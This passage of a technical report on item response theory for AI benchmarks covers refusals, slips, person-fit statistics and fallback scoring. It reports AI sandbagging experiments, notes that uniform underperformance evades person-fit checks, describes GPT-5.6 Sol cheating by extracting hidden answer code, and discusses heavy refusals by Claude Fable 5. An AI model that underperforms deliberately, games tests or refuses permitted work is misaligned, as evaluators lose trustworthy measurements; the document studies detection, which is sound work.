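| Variational inference | 4PL | 72.0% | 0.694 | 0.909 |
| Deep-IRT (neural) | 1PL | 79.7% | 0.852 | 0.970 |
| PSN-IRT (neural) | 4PL | 80.0% | 0.849 | 1.000 |

PSN-IRT and maximum likelihood both fit a 4PL, so PSN-IRT's eight-point lead is not evidence for ceilings. PSN-IRT's accuracy is 0.2 points higher than that of Deep-IRT, an earlier neural extension of the 1PL, and its AUROC is slightly lower. The gap in rank agreement is also tiny. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, and a value of 0.970 means that the two rankings disagree about one pair.

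The paper reports that PSN-IRT worked best with the 4PL. This comparison is fairer because the estimator stays the same. Better predictions still would not show that a particular item's ceiling is right. With eight strong systems, a single failure lowers their observed pass rate from 100% to 87.5%.

When the researchers refitted PSN-IRT on random subsets of the items, the ceilings correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with those from the full fit, and the floors at 0.83 to 0.88. But every fit used the same 12 systems, so one system's slip on an item could affect both estimates, and a new panel might give a different ceiling. Jiang and colleagues tested a neural estimator of this type, and their warning about small or unusually distributed panels applies to these data. The researchers also trained PSN-IRT on right/wrong results alone, without refusal labels.

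### An acceptance procedure

An evaluator can check whether an extra parameter works on their own panel by simulating data with known refusals and slips. The procedure below is a proposal assembled from standard checks. It assumes a benchmark of 300 items, and its numbers are only examples.

1. Fit a 2PL with priors, leaving refused cells blank. Use the estimated abilities and item parameters as the true values in the simulation, so that the simulated panel has about the same size and clusters as the real one.
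2. Generate 100 response matrices for each of three cases. In the first, systems neither refuse nor slip. In the second, every system slips on 10% of the answers it knows on 30 chosen items. In the third, ten strict systems refuse 30 items on one topic, and the simulation scores those refusals as failures.
3. Fit each matrix with and without the extra parameter, using the software and priors intended for the real data.
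4. Compare the estimates with the true values.
5. Fit both versions to the real data and compare their predictions of held-out results.

Existing software covers only part of this. *Monte Carlo Simulation-Based Sample-Size Planning for Item Response Theory* describes a package that simulates the 1PL and 2PL but not the 4PL. The package can remove responses at random or by design, but its listed options do not include data missing not at random, as refusals often are. The evaluator will have to write the code for the second step.

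For the third step, the richer model's fit should start from the simpler model's solution, with ceilings just below 1, and then be repeated from several other starting points. If the richer model's likelihood is lower than the simpler model's, including any penalty from the priors they share, the optimisation has failed and the comparison is invalid. Richer models may also need longer to fit. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) ran its 2PL for 4,000 rounds of optimisation and its 3PL for 6,000, and kept the best solution found along the way.

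For the fourth step, Zhang and colleagues provide suitable measures from their own 4PL simulations, which also used 100 data sets:

bias = (1/M) Σ (estimate − true value)

mean squared error = (1/M) Σ (estimate − true value)²

M is the number of simulated data sets. The evaluator should also count how often the 95% intervals contain the true value. With 100 data sets, a count from 91 to 99 is consistent with correct intervals.

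The fitted ceilings should stay close to 1 in the first case and be near 0.9 on the 30 affected items in the second. In the third case, the main result to check is the estimated ability of the ten strict systems. A shared ceiling will probably leave those estimates too low, for the reasons given in the section on floors and ceilings. If so, the evaluator needs refusal labels and the two-trait model, even if the fitted ceilings were accurate in the second case.

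Items with almost no variation in results need a separate check. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which used nine systems and 40 runs per item, rejected any set of items in which an item's difficulty estimate had a standard error of 5 or more. Standard errors were normally between 0.15 and 1.0, but they could exceed 100,000 for an item that every system nearly always passed or nearly always failed.

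For the held-out comparison, the evaluator can hide single cells or whole systems. Hiding whole systems tests a ceiling more strictly, because none of their answers are used to estimate it. The evaluator estimates the item parameters from four fifths of the systems, calculates the likelihood of the remaining systems' rows, and repeats this until every system has been left out once. The evaluator should leave out closely related systems together, such as two versions of the same system, since they may fail the same items.

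This test penalises spurious ceilings. Suppose one of four strong systems fails an item by chance and the fitted ceiling is 0.75. If the next strong system has a 99% chance of passing, the expected log-loss on that cell is 0.30, compared with 0.06 for a correct prediction.

With repeated runs, even perfect predictions have a log-loss above zero. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* therefore rescales the held-out log-likelihood:

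pseudo-R² = (LL_model − LL_null) / (LL_sat − LL_null)

LL_null is the log-likelihood from predicting 50% for every cell, and LL_sat is the log-likelihood from predicting each cell's observed pass rate. The maximum value is 1, and a negative value means the fit predicts worse than a coin toss.

The evaluator should keep the ceilings only if they stay near 1 in the first simulated case, come out close to their true values in the second, and improve held-out predictions in nearly every split of the real data. Floors should pass similar tests, with lucky guesses in place of slips. If the ceilings fail, the evaluator can set them all to 1 and add them again when more strong systems are available.

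## Finding systems whose failures do not fit the model

A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a system's pattern of passes and failures is, given its estimated ability. It can therefore show that one system's results are unusual, which floors and ceilings cannot do because they describe items. Testing agencies use these statistics to look for cheating, and survey researchers use them to find careless respondents.

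### The l_z statistic

One of the most popular versions, l_z, comes from a 1985 paper by Drasgow, Levine and Williams. It starts from the log-likelihood of the system's row:

ℓ = Σ [y·ln P + (1 − y)·ln(1 − P)]

As before, y is the result (1 or 0) and P is the predicted chance of a pass. The statistic subtracts the value of ℓ that the item response model predicts on average and divides by the standard deviation:

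l_z = (ℓ − E(ℓ)) / √Var(ℓ)

E(ℓ) = Σ [P·ln P + (1 − P)·ln(1 − P)]

Var(ℓ) = Σ P(1 − P)·[ln(P/(1 − P))]²

A strongly negative l_z means that the row is much less probable than a typical row at that ability.

Systems B and C from the first response matrix both passed three of five items. With difficulties from −2 to 2, the 1PL gives both an ability of 0.59, which leads to these values:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
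|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a pass | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| B's result | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Log-probability of B's result | −2.66 | −0.19 | −0.44 | −0.92 | −0.22 | −4.43 |
| C's result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Log-probability of C's result | −0.07 | −0.19 | −0.44 | −0.51 | −0.22 | −1.43 |

The expected log-likelihood is −2.53 and its standard deviation is 1.11, so l_z is about −1.7 for B and +1.0 for C. More than half of B's log-likelihood comes from its failure on the easiest item. A system that failed the two easiest items and passed the other three would also have the same total, but its l_z would be −4.4.

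B's row is only mildly suspicious. There are ten ways to pass exactly three of five items, and their probabilities imply that 8% of systems with this total would produce a row at least as improbable as B's. If l_z had a standard normal distribution, only about 4% of systems would score as low as B, but five items are too few for that approximation.

### Choosing a cutoff

The approximation can also fail on long tests. The formula treats the system's ability as known, but the evaluator estimates it from the same responses, and the estimate adapts to some of their oddities. The statistic therefore varies less than the formula implies. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives a simple correction, which replaces the variance with

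Σ P(1 − P)w² − SE² · (Σ P′w)²

where w = ln(P/(1 − P)), P′ is again the slope of P, and SE is the standard error of the ability estimate.

The correction matters most for very strong and very weak systems. Suppose a long test has items with equal slopes and difficulties spread evenly from −2 to 2. The correction is zero for a system with an ability of 0, but it removes about 64% of the variance for a system with an ability of 2. An evaluator who used the uncorrected statistic with the usual 5% cutoff of −1.64 would flag only about 0.3% of ordinary systems at that ability and miss many real anomalies among the strongest systems.

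In Sinharay's simulations of tests with 12 to 72 items, the corrected statistic flagged 1.1% to 1.2% of ordinary test-takers when the nominal rate was 1%. But its derivation assumes that the item parameters are known exactly, which is unrealistic for a panel of 50 or 100 AI systems. A practical alternative is to calculate l_z for every system in the panel and use a low percentile as the cutoff.

### Which refusals produce a poor fit

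Person-fit statistics can detect refusals only on certain items. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 items, 20 at each of the five difficulties above, and a system with an ability of 1 refuses ten of them. If the evaluator scores refusals as failures, the 1PL gives roughly these results on average:

| Refused items | Estimated ability | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ten of the 20 easiest | 0.42 | −4.7 |
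| Ten of the 20 hardest | 0.83 | +0.8 |

Refusing easy items makes a system fit the model very poorly, but refusing hard items makes its responses look more regular than usual, because it would have failed most of those items anyway. A system that refuses mainly the items it finds difficult will therefore usually pass a person-fit check.

The statistic also works only when items differ in difficulty. In the earlier example of a system that refused 20 of 100 identical items, every row with 80 passes is equally probable, so l_z is exactly 0. Fitted ceilings also weaken the check, because they make failures on easy items less surprising.

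### An experiment with prompted caution

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether l_z can detect *sandbagging*, which usually means deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. They used 196 direct requests from HarmBench, where a refusal scores 1. In a system prompt, they told each system that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They framed this instruction in three ways (plainly, with a persona, or with an incentive) and gave it one of three scopes.

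The auditor had the item parameters but no unaltered run of the same system for comparison. The cutoff was −0.87, the 10th percentile among 171 unaltered systems, which fixed the false-positive rate at 10%. Under a standard normal distribution, the cutoff would have been −1.28. The smaller spread is expected from Sinharay's analysis, although other features of the fit could also contribute. The table shows how many altered runs fell below the cutoff.

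| Where the extra caution applied | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's weakest harm category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

The first two scopes make a system refuse some difficult requests but comply with easier ones elsewhere, which is the pattern l_z detects. The result did not require all 196 items. With 100 items and the plain framing, l_z flagged all 11 runs with caution in one category and one of the 11 runs with caution everywhere.

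The samples are small. Even if the 31 runs are independent, the 95% interval for the 90% detection rate is about 75% to 97%. A 10% false-positive rate is also high for routine screening. If ten of 200 systems behaved this way, the evaluator would catch about nine of them but also flag 19 ordinary systems, so about two thirds of the flags would be false alarms. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the 10% as a policy choice, and an evaluator with less time for follow-up could choose a stricter cutoff.

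### Why a uniform change looks like a different ability

If a system becomes stricter by the same amount δ on every item, its chance of refusing becomes

σ(a(θ + δ − b))

This is exactly the curve of an unaltered system with strictness θ + δ. The evaluator's estimate of θ rises by about δ, and the row fits the model as well as before. Suppose System C, which passed the three easiest of the five items, becomes stricter and passes the fourth as well. Its estimated θ rises from 0.59 to 1.93, but its l_z is +0.7, which is unremarkable.

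Person-fit statistics still flagged more than 10% of the runs in which the caution instruction applied to every item, so the instruction probably affected answers to some items more than others. Flags were most common under the incentive framing, but the experiment does not establish why.

Comparing a system's new ability estimate with its earlier one can detect a uniform change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each system's θ from 40 items and flagged the run if θ had moved by more than the smallest gap that 40 items can resolve at that level. This caught 84% of the runs with caution everywhere, including all 17 that person-fit had missed under the plain and persona framings. The median increase in θ was 1.69, which multiplies the odds of refusing an item with a discrimination of 1 by about five.

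When the caution applied only to one category or after a trigger phrase, θ rose by just 0.24 to 0.35, so the two checks complement each other. Together they caught 94% to 97% of the altered runs in each scope. But flagging any system that fails either check produces at least as many false alarms as using person-fit alone.

The comparison works only if the two estimates are on the same scale and the earlier one reflects the system's normal behaviour. If a system behaved the same way in both evaluations, the comparison would show no shift.

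### What the experiment leaves open about hidden skill

The instruction in this experiment raised the systems' scores, because refusals score higher on HarmBench. A system that hides a skill on a capability test has to lower its score, and the experiment does not show that either check would detect this. The arithmetic of l_z is the same whether scores are raised or lowered, but it may be easier for systems to refuse more requests than to fail questions in a recognisable pattern.

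In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small systems to underperform deliberately on 2,000 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini largely ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B complied, and its accuracy fell from 57.6% to 41.8% in psychology and from 26.4% to 15.6% in law.

Cacioli expected accuracy below the 10% chance rate, which would suggest that a system recognised the right answers and avoided them. None of the systems fell below chance in any subject. Llama's answers instead shifted towards the middle of the list, and 58% of them were E or F. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

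Cacioli did not calculate person-fit statistics. These should show a poor fit for a system that answers some questions normally and picks the rest by position, because it will fail many easy items. But a system that picks every answer by position will pass about 10% of items at every difficulty. A 3PL model with a floor of 0.1 would fit its responses well and give it a very low ability estimate.

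Both experiments also used prompts to produce the behaviour, but a developer could train it into a system. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that prompted systems may be easier to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that investigators could not reliably distinguish systems trained to underperform on capability tests from ordinary ones.

### Following up a flagged system

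Poor fit may indicate a problem, but it does not identify the cause. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing, cheating and an unusual approach to the questions as possible reasons for poor fit on a mathematics test. Sinharay recommends using person-fit statistics only alongside other evidence, such as seating charts or interviews when cheating is suspected.

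The same ambiguity appears in AI results. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, tested 71 systems on medical exam questions and looked for systems that did better on harder items than on easier ones. A small system trained for coding passed 9.6% of the easy items and 13.7% of the medium ones. With 100 items in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

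Unusable outputs could also explain the misfit, because the scoring script counted any response other than a single letter as a failure. Luo and colleagues suggest that such systems respond to a question's surface format rather than its difficulty, but acknowledge that the cause for any particular system is still unknown.

To find the cause, an evaluator can work through these checks:

1. Check the refusal labels. Leave refused and unusable cells blank, then estimate the ability and l_z again. In the example with ten refused easy items, this would bring the ability back to about 1 and l_z to about 0. If the fit remains poor, refusals are not the whole explanation.
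2. Read the transcripts of the most surprising failures. Sort the failed items by their predicted chance of a pass and start at the top. For System B, this is item 1, which it had a 93% chance of passing. The transcript may show a formatting error, a misread question or an explicit decision to answer badly.
3. Rerun those items several times, with separate launches, to see whether the failures were slips. If the system keeps failing, look for a lasting cause, such as a topic it avoids.
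4. On multiple-choice tests, count how often the system picks each option and compare the counts with an ordinary run. This would have revealed Llama's preference for E and F immediately.
5. Compare the responses with saved ones to check that the provider still serves the same system. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new responses from 16 hosted systems on 500 items and matched each to the most similar set of saved responses. This correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct systems. It can work even when ability estimates are too close to separate two systems, because such pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 items across the eight benchmarks.

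## What to report to a developer, and how the score changes

A developer who sees only the raw scores, 60% for System A and 52.5% for System B, cannot tell that B refused 60 of the 200 items. A one-page report can include both the refusals and the results under each scoring rule.

### A one-page report on Systems A and B

Both systems and their repeated and forced runs are invented. As in the section on the two-trait model, half of the items are easy (b = −1) and half are hard (b = 1), with a = 1 for all of them. System B refused 30 easy items and 30 hard ones.

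| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score (refusals count as failures) | 60% (53% to 67%) | 52.5% (46% to 59%) |
| Refusal rate | 0% | 30% |
| Score on attempted items | 60% (53% to 67%) | 75% (68% to 82%) |
| Bounds on the score with every item attempted | 60% | 52.5% to 82.5% |
| The same bounds after a forced run | 60% | 67.5% to 77.5% |
| Ability if refusals count as failures | 0.51 (0.20 to 0.83) | 0.13 (−0.19 to 0.44) |
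| Ability if the evaluator drops refusals | 0.51 (0.20 to 0.83) | 1.35 (0.94 to 1.76) |
| Ability under the two-trait model | 0.52 (0.21 to 0.83) | 1.21 (0.82 to 1.60) |
| Results that changed on a second run | 12 of 50 | 2 of 34 |

The brackets contain 95% intervals for new items of the same kind. For the first two ability rows, they come from the standard error

SE = 1/√(Σ a²P(1 − P))

where the sum runs over the scored items. At A's ability of 0.51, P is 0.82 on an easy item and 0.38 on a hard one, so the sum is 38.4 and the standard error is 0.16. The two-trait row keeps the earlier assumptions about the population and B's refusal trait, and places A's refusal trait one standard deviation below average.

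As before, A leads if refusals count as failures, and B leads if the evaluator drops them. On the ability scale, A's lead is 1.7 times its standard error in the first case, and B's is 3.2 times in the second. But B's lead depends on the assumption that B would do as well on the items it refused as on similar items it attempted.

The forced run tests that assumption. As in the earlier example of a second pass, B answered 40 of its 60 refused items, got 30 right and refused the other 20 again. Its score would be 135/200 = 67.5% if it could have solved none of those 20, and 155/200 = 77.5% if it could have solved them all. The whole range is now above A's 60%, but at the low end B's lead is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could still explain it.

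For the last row, the evaluator chose 50 items at random and ran each once more. A attempted all 50 both times, and its result changed on 12. B attempted 34 both times, and its result changed on two. B refused another 14 both times and the remaining two in only one run. A therefore slips more often than B, while B's refusals are mostly stable. The samples are small, so the 95% intervals for the share of results that changed are wide, at 14% to 37% for A and 2% to 19% for B.

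The page should also list the version of each system, the dates, the prompts, and any outside filter. If another system answered some of the refused items, the evaluator should name it and count those items.

### Which figure suits which decision

A user choosing a product needs the raw score, measured through the interface they will use, because a refusal leaves them without an answer even if the system could have answered correctly. The raw score applies only if the user's questions resemble those in the benchmark. Someone who never asks about the topics B refuses would see a success rate closer to 75%.

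A developer checking for a dangerous capability needs an estimate that does not treat refusal as inability, because users may get around refusals and a later version may refuse less. Suppose the developer requires extra safeguards for any system that could score 70%. B's raw score is far below that, but its range after the forced run includes 70%, so the developer cannot rule the capability out.

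The next step would be to test a version with fewer safeguards. METR (2026) received what it calls a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol along with the final one for an evaluation focused on capabilities.

A training team needs refusals and slips reported separately because the remedies differ. Training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones might reduce B's refusals, but it would not make A more reliable. If an outside filter caused the refusals, the remedy is to adjust the filter, because retraining the system would not reduce them.

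For agents, the team also needs to know when each refusal happened. LatchBio, which tests AI systems on biological data analysis, found that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of refusals by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came after the system had started work. In the median run of this kind, the system had executed four commands before refusing. LatchBio suggests that the system had looked at the task's raw data by then, so a team that read only the prompts could miss what triggered the refusal.

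### Scores with a fallback system

Some published scores now combine answers from two models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers to screen prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI development. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, a flagged prompt sent through the API produced a refusal, which the evaluator could count as a failure or retry on the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus automatically. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who saved only the answers would have attributed Opus's answers to Fable.

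Having a second system answer the items the first one refused amounts to another scoring rule for refusals. If A answered the 60 items that B refused and passed 60% of them, the pair would score (105 + 36)/200 = 70.5%. That score reflects what a user of the combined product would get, but it doesn't measure either system's ability.

*Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, reports scores with fallback to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and scores with every fallback-assisted task counted as a failure. The two benchmarks below show how much the effect of counting these tasks as failures can vary. The last two rows are calculations from the published figures.

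| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 267 | 262 |
| Fallback-assisted tasks | 23 | 195 |
| Score with fallback | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Score if assisted tasks count as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Score if the evaluator drops assisted tasks | 86.5% | 41.8% |
| Bounds | 79.0% to 87.6% | 10.7% to 85.1% |

On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, the choice of rule makes little difference. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (41.8%), and the fallback-assisted runs completed 32 of 195. Another system therefore took part in most of the tasks behind the blended score of 22.9%. The 41.8% may overestimate performance on the whole benchmark, because the classifiers may have stopped the harder tasks. The overall Vals Index fell only from 67.87% to 66.85%, so a reader could not detect the change on SRE Bench from the index alone.

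The effect on a ranking can be just as large. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company enabled the fallback because the model often refused questions, especially about biology and cybersecurity. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

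We can use these two scores to put limits on how well Fable 5 did by itself. The 37.6 points it lost came from questions that Opus answered correctly, so Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It got 55.56% of all questions right while attempting at most 62.4%, so its accuracy on attempted questions was at least 89%. Its rank of 94th mostly reflects the classifiers rather than its knowledge of science.

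Evaluators using Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, instead compared systems on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without Opus. On those tasks, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives pass rates of 22.8% for Fable, 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. When the evaluators included the tasks that Opus took over, Fable's rate was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. The article also gives a refusal rate of about 35%, which is hard to reconcile with its pass rates. Fable passed 22.8% of tasks alone and 17.6% with Opus, and these rates average 22.0% only if Opus took over about 15% of the tasks.

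Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a widely used index of AI systems, included Opus's fallback answers in Fable 5's score of 64.9. The fallback occurred on about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic says it occurs in under 5% of sessions on average, so ordinary users may trigger the safeguards less often than the benchmark suggests.

Fallback also makes the difference between a system and its replacement look smaller than it is. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, about 7 points more than Opus 4.8, with Opus answering 9% of the questions as the fallback. Opus also answered those questions in its own test, so the whole lead must come from the other 91%, where the lead would be nearly 8 points.

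A later ranking by Artificial Analysis, on a newer version of the index, lists the system as "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback, 60)". This label shows that the score belongs to a pair of models. In its methodology for version 5.0.1, the company accepts that a system's score may be lower if every available interface to it blocks a question, and calls the effect "not material". It treats abstentions differently. The net score on AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of factual knowledge, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions.

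Developers publish refusal rates as well as capability scores. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports refusals of harmless requests under safeguards. Developers can also publish results for a less restricted version. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the ProgramBench results were for Claude Mythos 5, because Fable's classifiers block that benchmark's tasks. Fable and Mythos share an underlying system, so the Mythos score is relevant to what Fable could do without its classifiers, but it is a poor guide to what a Fable user would receive.

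### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme example of how a scoring rule can change a result, although the rule concerned cheating rather than refusal. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public system it had tested with the same agent software.

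| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures and then as successes is like computing worst-case bounds for refusals, and the two results differ by a factor of more than 20. Discarding the attempts is not neutral, because it left no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

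Sol's ranking against other systems also depends on how cheating is scored. The Decoder compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR had earlier measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Sol's time horizon is somewhat shorter than that if cheating counts as failure and far longer if it counts as success. The Decoder adds that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so the higher figures would be unreliable even without cheating.

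METR still reached a conclusion about risk using other evidence, namely further benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research.

An evaluator in this position could also fix the bugs, clarify the rules and rerun the affected tasks. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a system cheats. Like a forced run on refused items, the rerun would replace some disputed outcomes with usable ones.

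### Item response scores compared with accuracy

The choice of statistical model can reorder systems even when all failures count as 0. Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, tested ten systems on ENEM, Brazil's national university admission exam. To estimate a single ability for each system, they used the exam authority's own 3PL parameters, which come from students' answers. The three most accurate systems kept their order. The other seven did not:

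| System | Accuracy | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 84.4% | 1.74 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.4% | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.1% | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.1% | 1.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1% | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 52.5% | 0.74 |

DeepSeek R1 is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o but has a much lower ability estimate. It passed 68% of the mathematics items, compared with GPT-4o's 30%, but did worse than GPT-4o in the other three subject areas. Mathematics is the hardest area for the students, so R1 probably passed more hard items and failed more easy ones. Failing easy items lowers a 3PL ability estimate heavily (explained in the section on floors and ceilings). Taschetto and Fileto did not test this explanation for R1's lower estimate.

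What a developer should do about R1's failures on easy items depends on their cause. R1 is a reasoning system, yet it passed only 67% of the natural science items, compared with 78% for the ordinary V3. Some of its outputs may have been cut off or unparseable. The researchers logged the full responses but recoded them as right or wrong for the analysis, so we can't tell from the scores whether this happened.

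A single ability score may also be too few for this exam, so Taschetto and Fileto fitted a second model with a separate ability for each subject area. R1's estimated ability in mathematics was 1.69, far above GPT-4o's −0.42. But when a model's success rate is close to that expected from guessing, a few lucky passes on hard items can have a large effect on these estimates. Llama 4 Scout passed 27% of the items and Maverick passed 32%, both close to the guessing rate, yet Scout's mathematics ability is 0.80 and Maverick's is −0.62. The published table has no uncertainty intervals, which would help readers judge such differences.

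Item parameters can also change a ranking by changing which items count. *Lost in Benchmarks*, whose neural 4PL method PSN-IRT appeared in the section on fitting, selected items by their Fisher information:

I(θ) = P′² / (P(1 − P))

Item information measures how much an item contributes to the precision of an ability estimate at θ. Under the 2PL, it equals a²P(1 − P), which the standard error formula above sums across items. An item with a = 1.5 contributes 0.56 when its difficulty matches the system's ability, but only 0.02 when its difficulty is three units below that ability. A benchmark full of easy items therefore does little to distinguish between strong systems.

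*Lost in Benchmarks* compared its rankings of strong systems with a reference order from two public leaderboards where people judge the answers. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of systems in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. τ was 0.24 with all the items and 0.90 with the 1,000 most informative ones. Using 1,000 random items was no better than using all of them.

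These values imply seven systems and 21 pairs, so the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from eight to one. This is encouraging, but the comparison uses just seven systems and ranks them by human preferences, which are not the same as ability. It also shows the effect of choosing better items, not of correcting for refusals or slips. The paper does not list each system's estimated ability next to its accuracy, so it does not show how many systems would change rank if a leaderboard switched from accuracy to estimated ability.

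### The objection to adjusted scores

An adjusted score describes behaviour that nobody observed, because B never attempted all 200 items. A user who buys access to B will also get its refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* similarly argues that a Fable 5 score without the classifiers would describe a version the public cannot use. The article adds that a score with the classifiers could become outdated, because Anthropic can retune them at any time. Anthropic has changed Fable's safeguards, and a revised system card says that the safeguard for AI development work now triggers a fallback to an Opus system.

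The objection is correct about what users receive, and the raw score is the right one for them. But reading the raw score as a measure of ability also requires an assumption about unobserved behaviour, that B would have failed all 60 refused items. The worst-case bounds avoid such assumptions. The forced run replaces part of the uncertainty with observed answers, leaving 20 unknown results instead of 60. This run assumes that the forced prompt did not change what B can do, which the evaluator can partly check by running the same prompt on the 140 items B had attempted.

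The ability estimates depend on more assumptions than the bounds do, including the values of the item parameters and, in the two-trait model, the correlation between refusal and ability. They should therefore come after the counts, with those assumptions stated next to them. A reader who rejects every adjustment can still use the counts of 105 right, 35 wrong and 60 refused.
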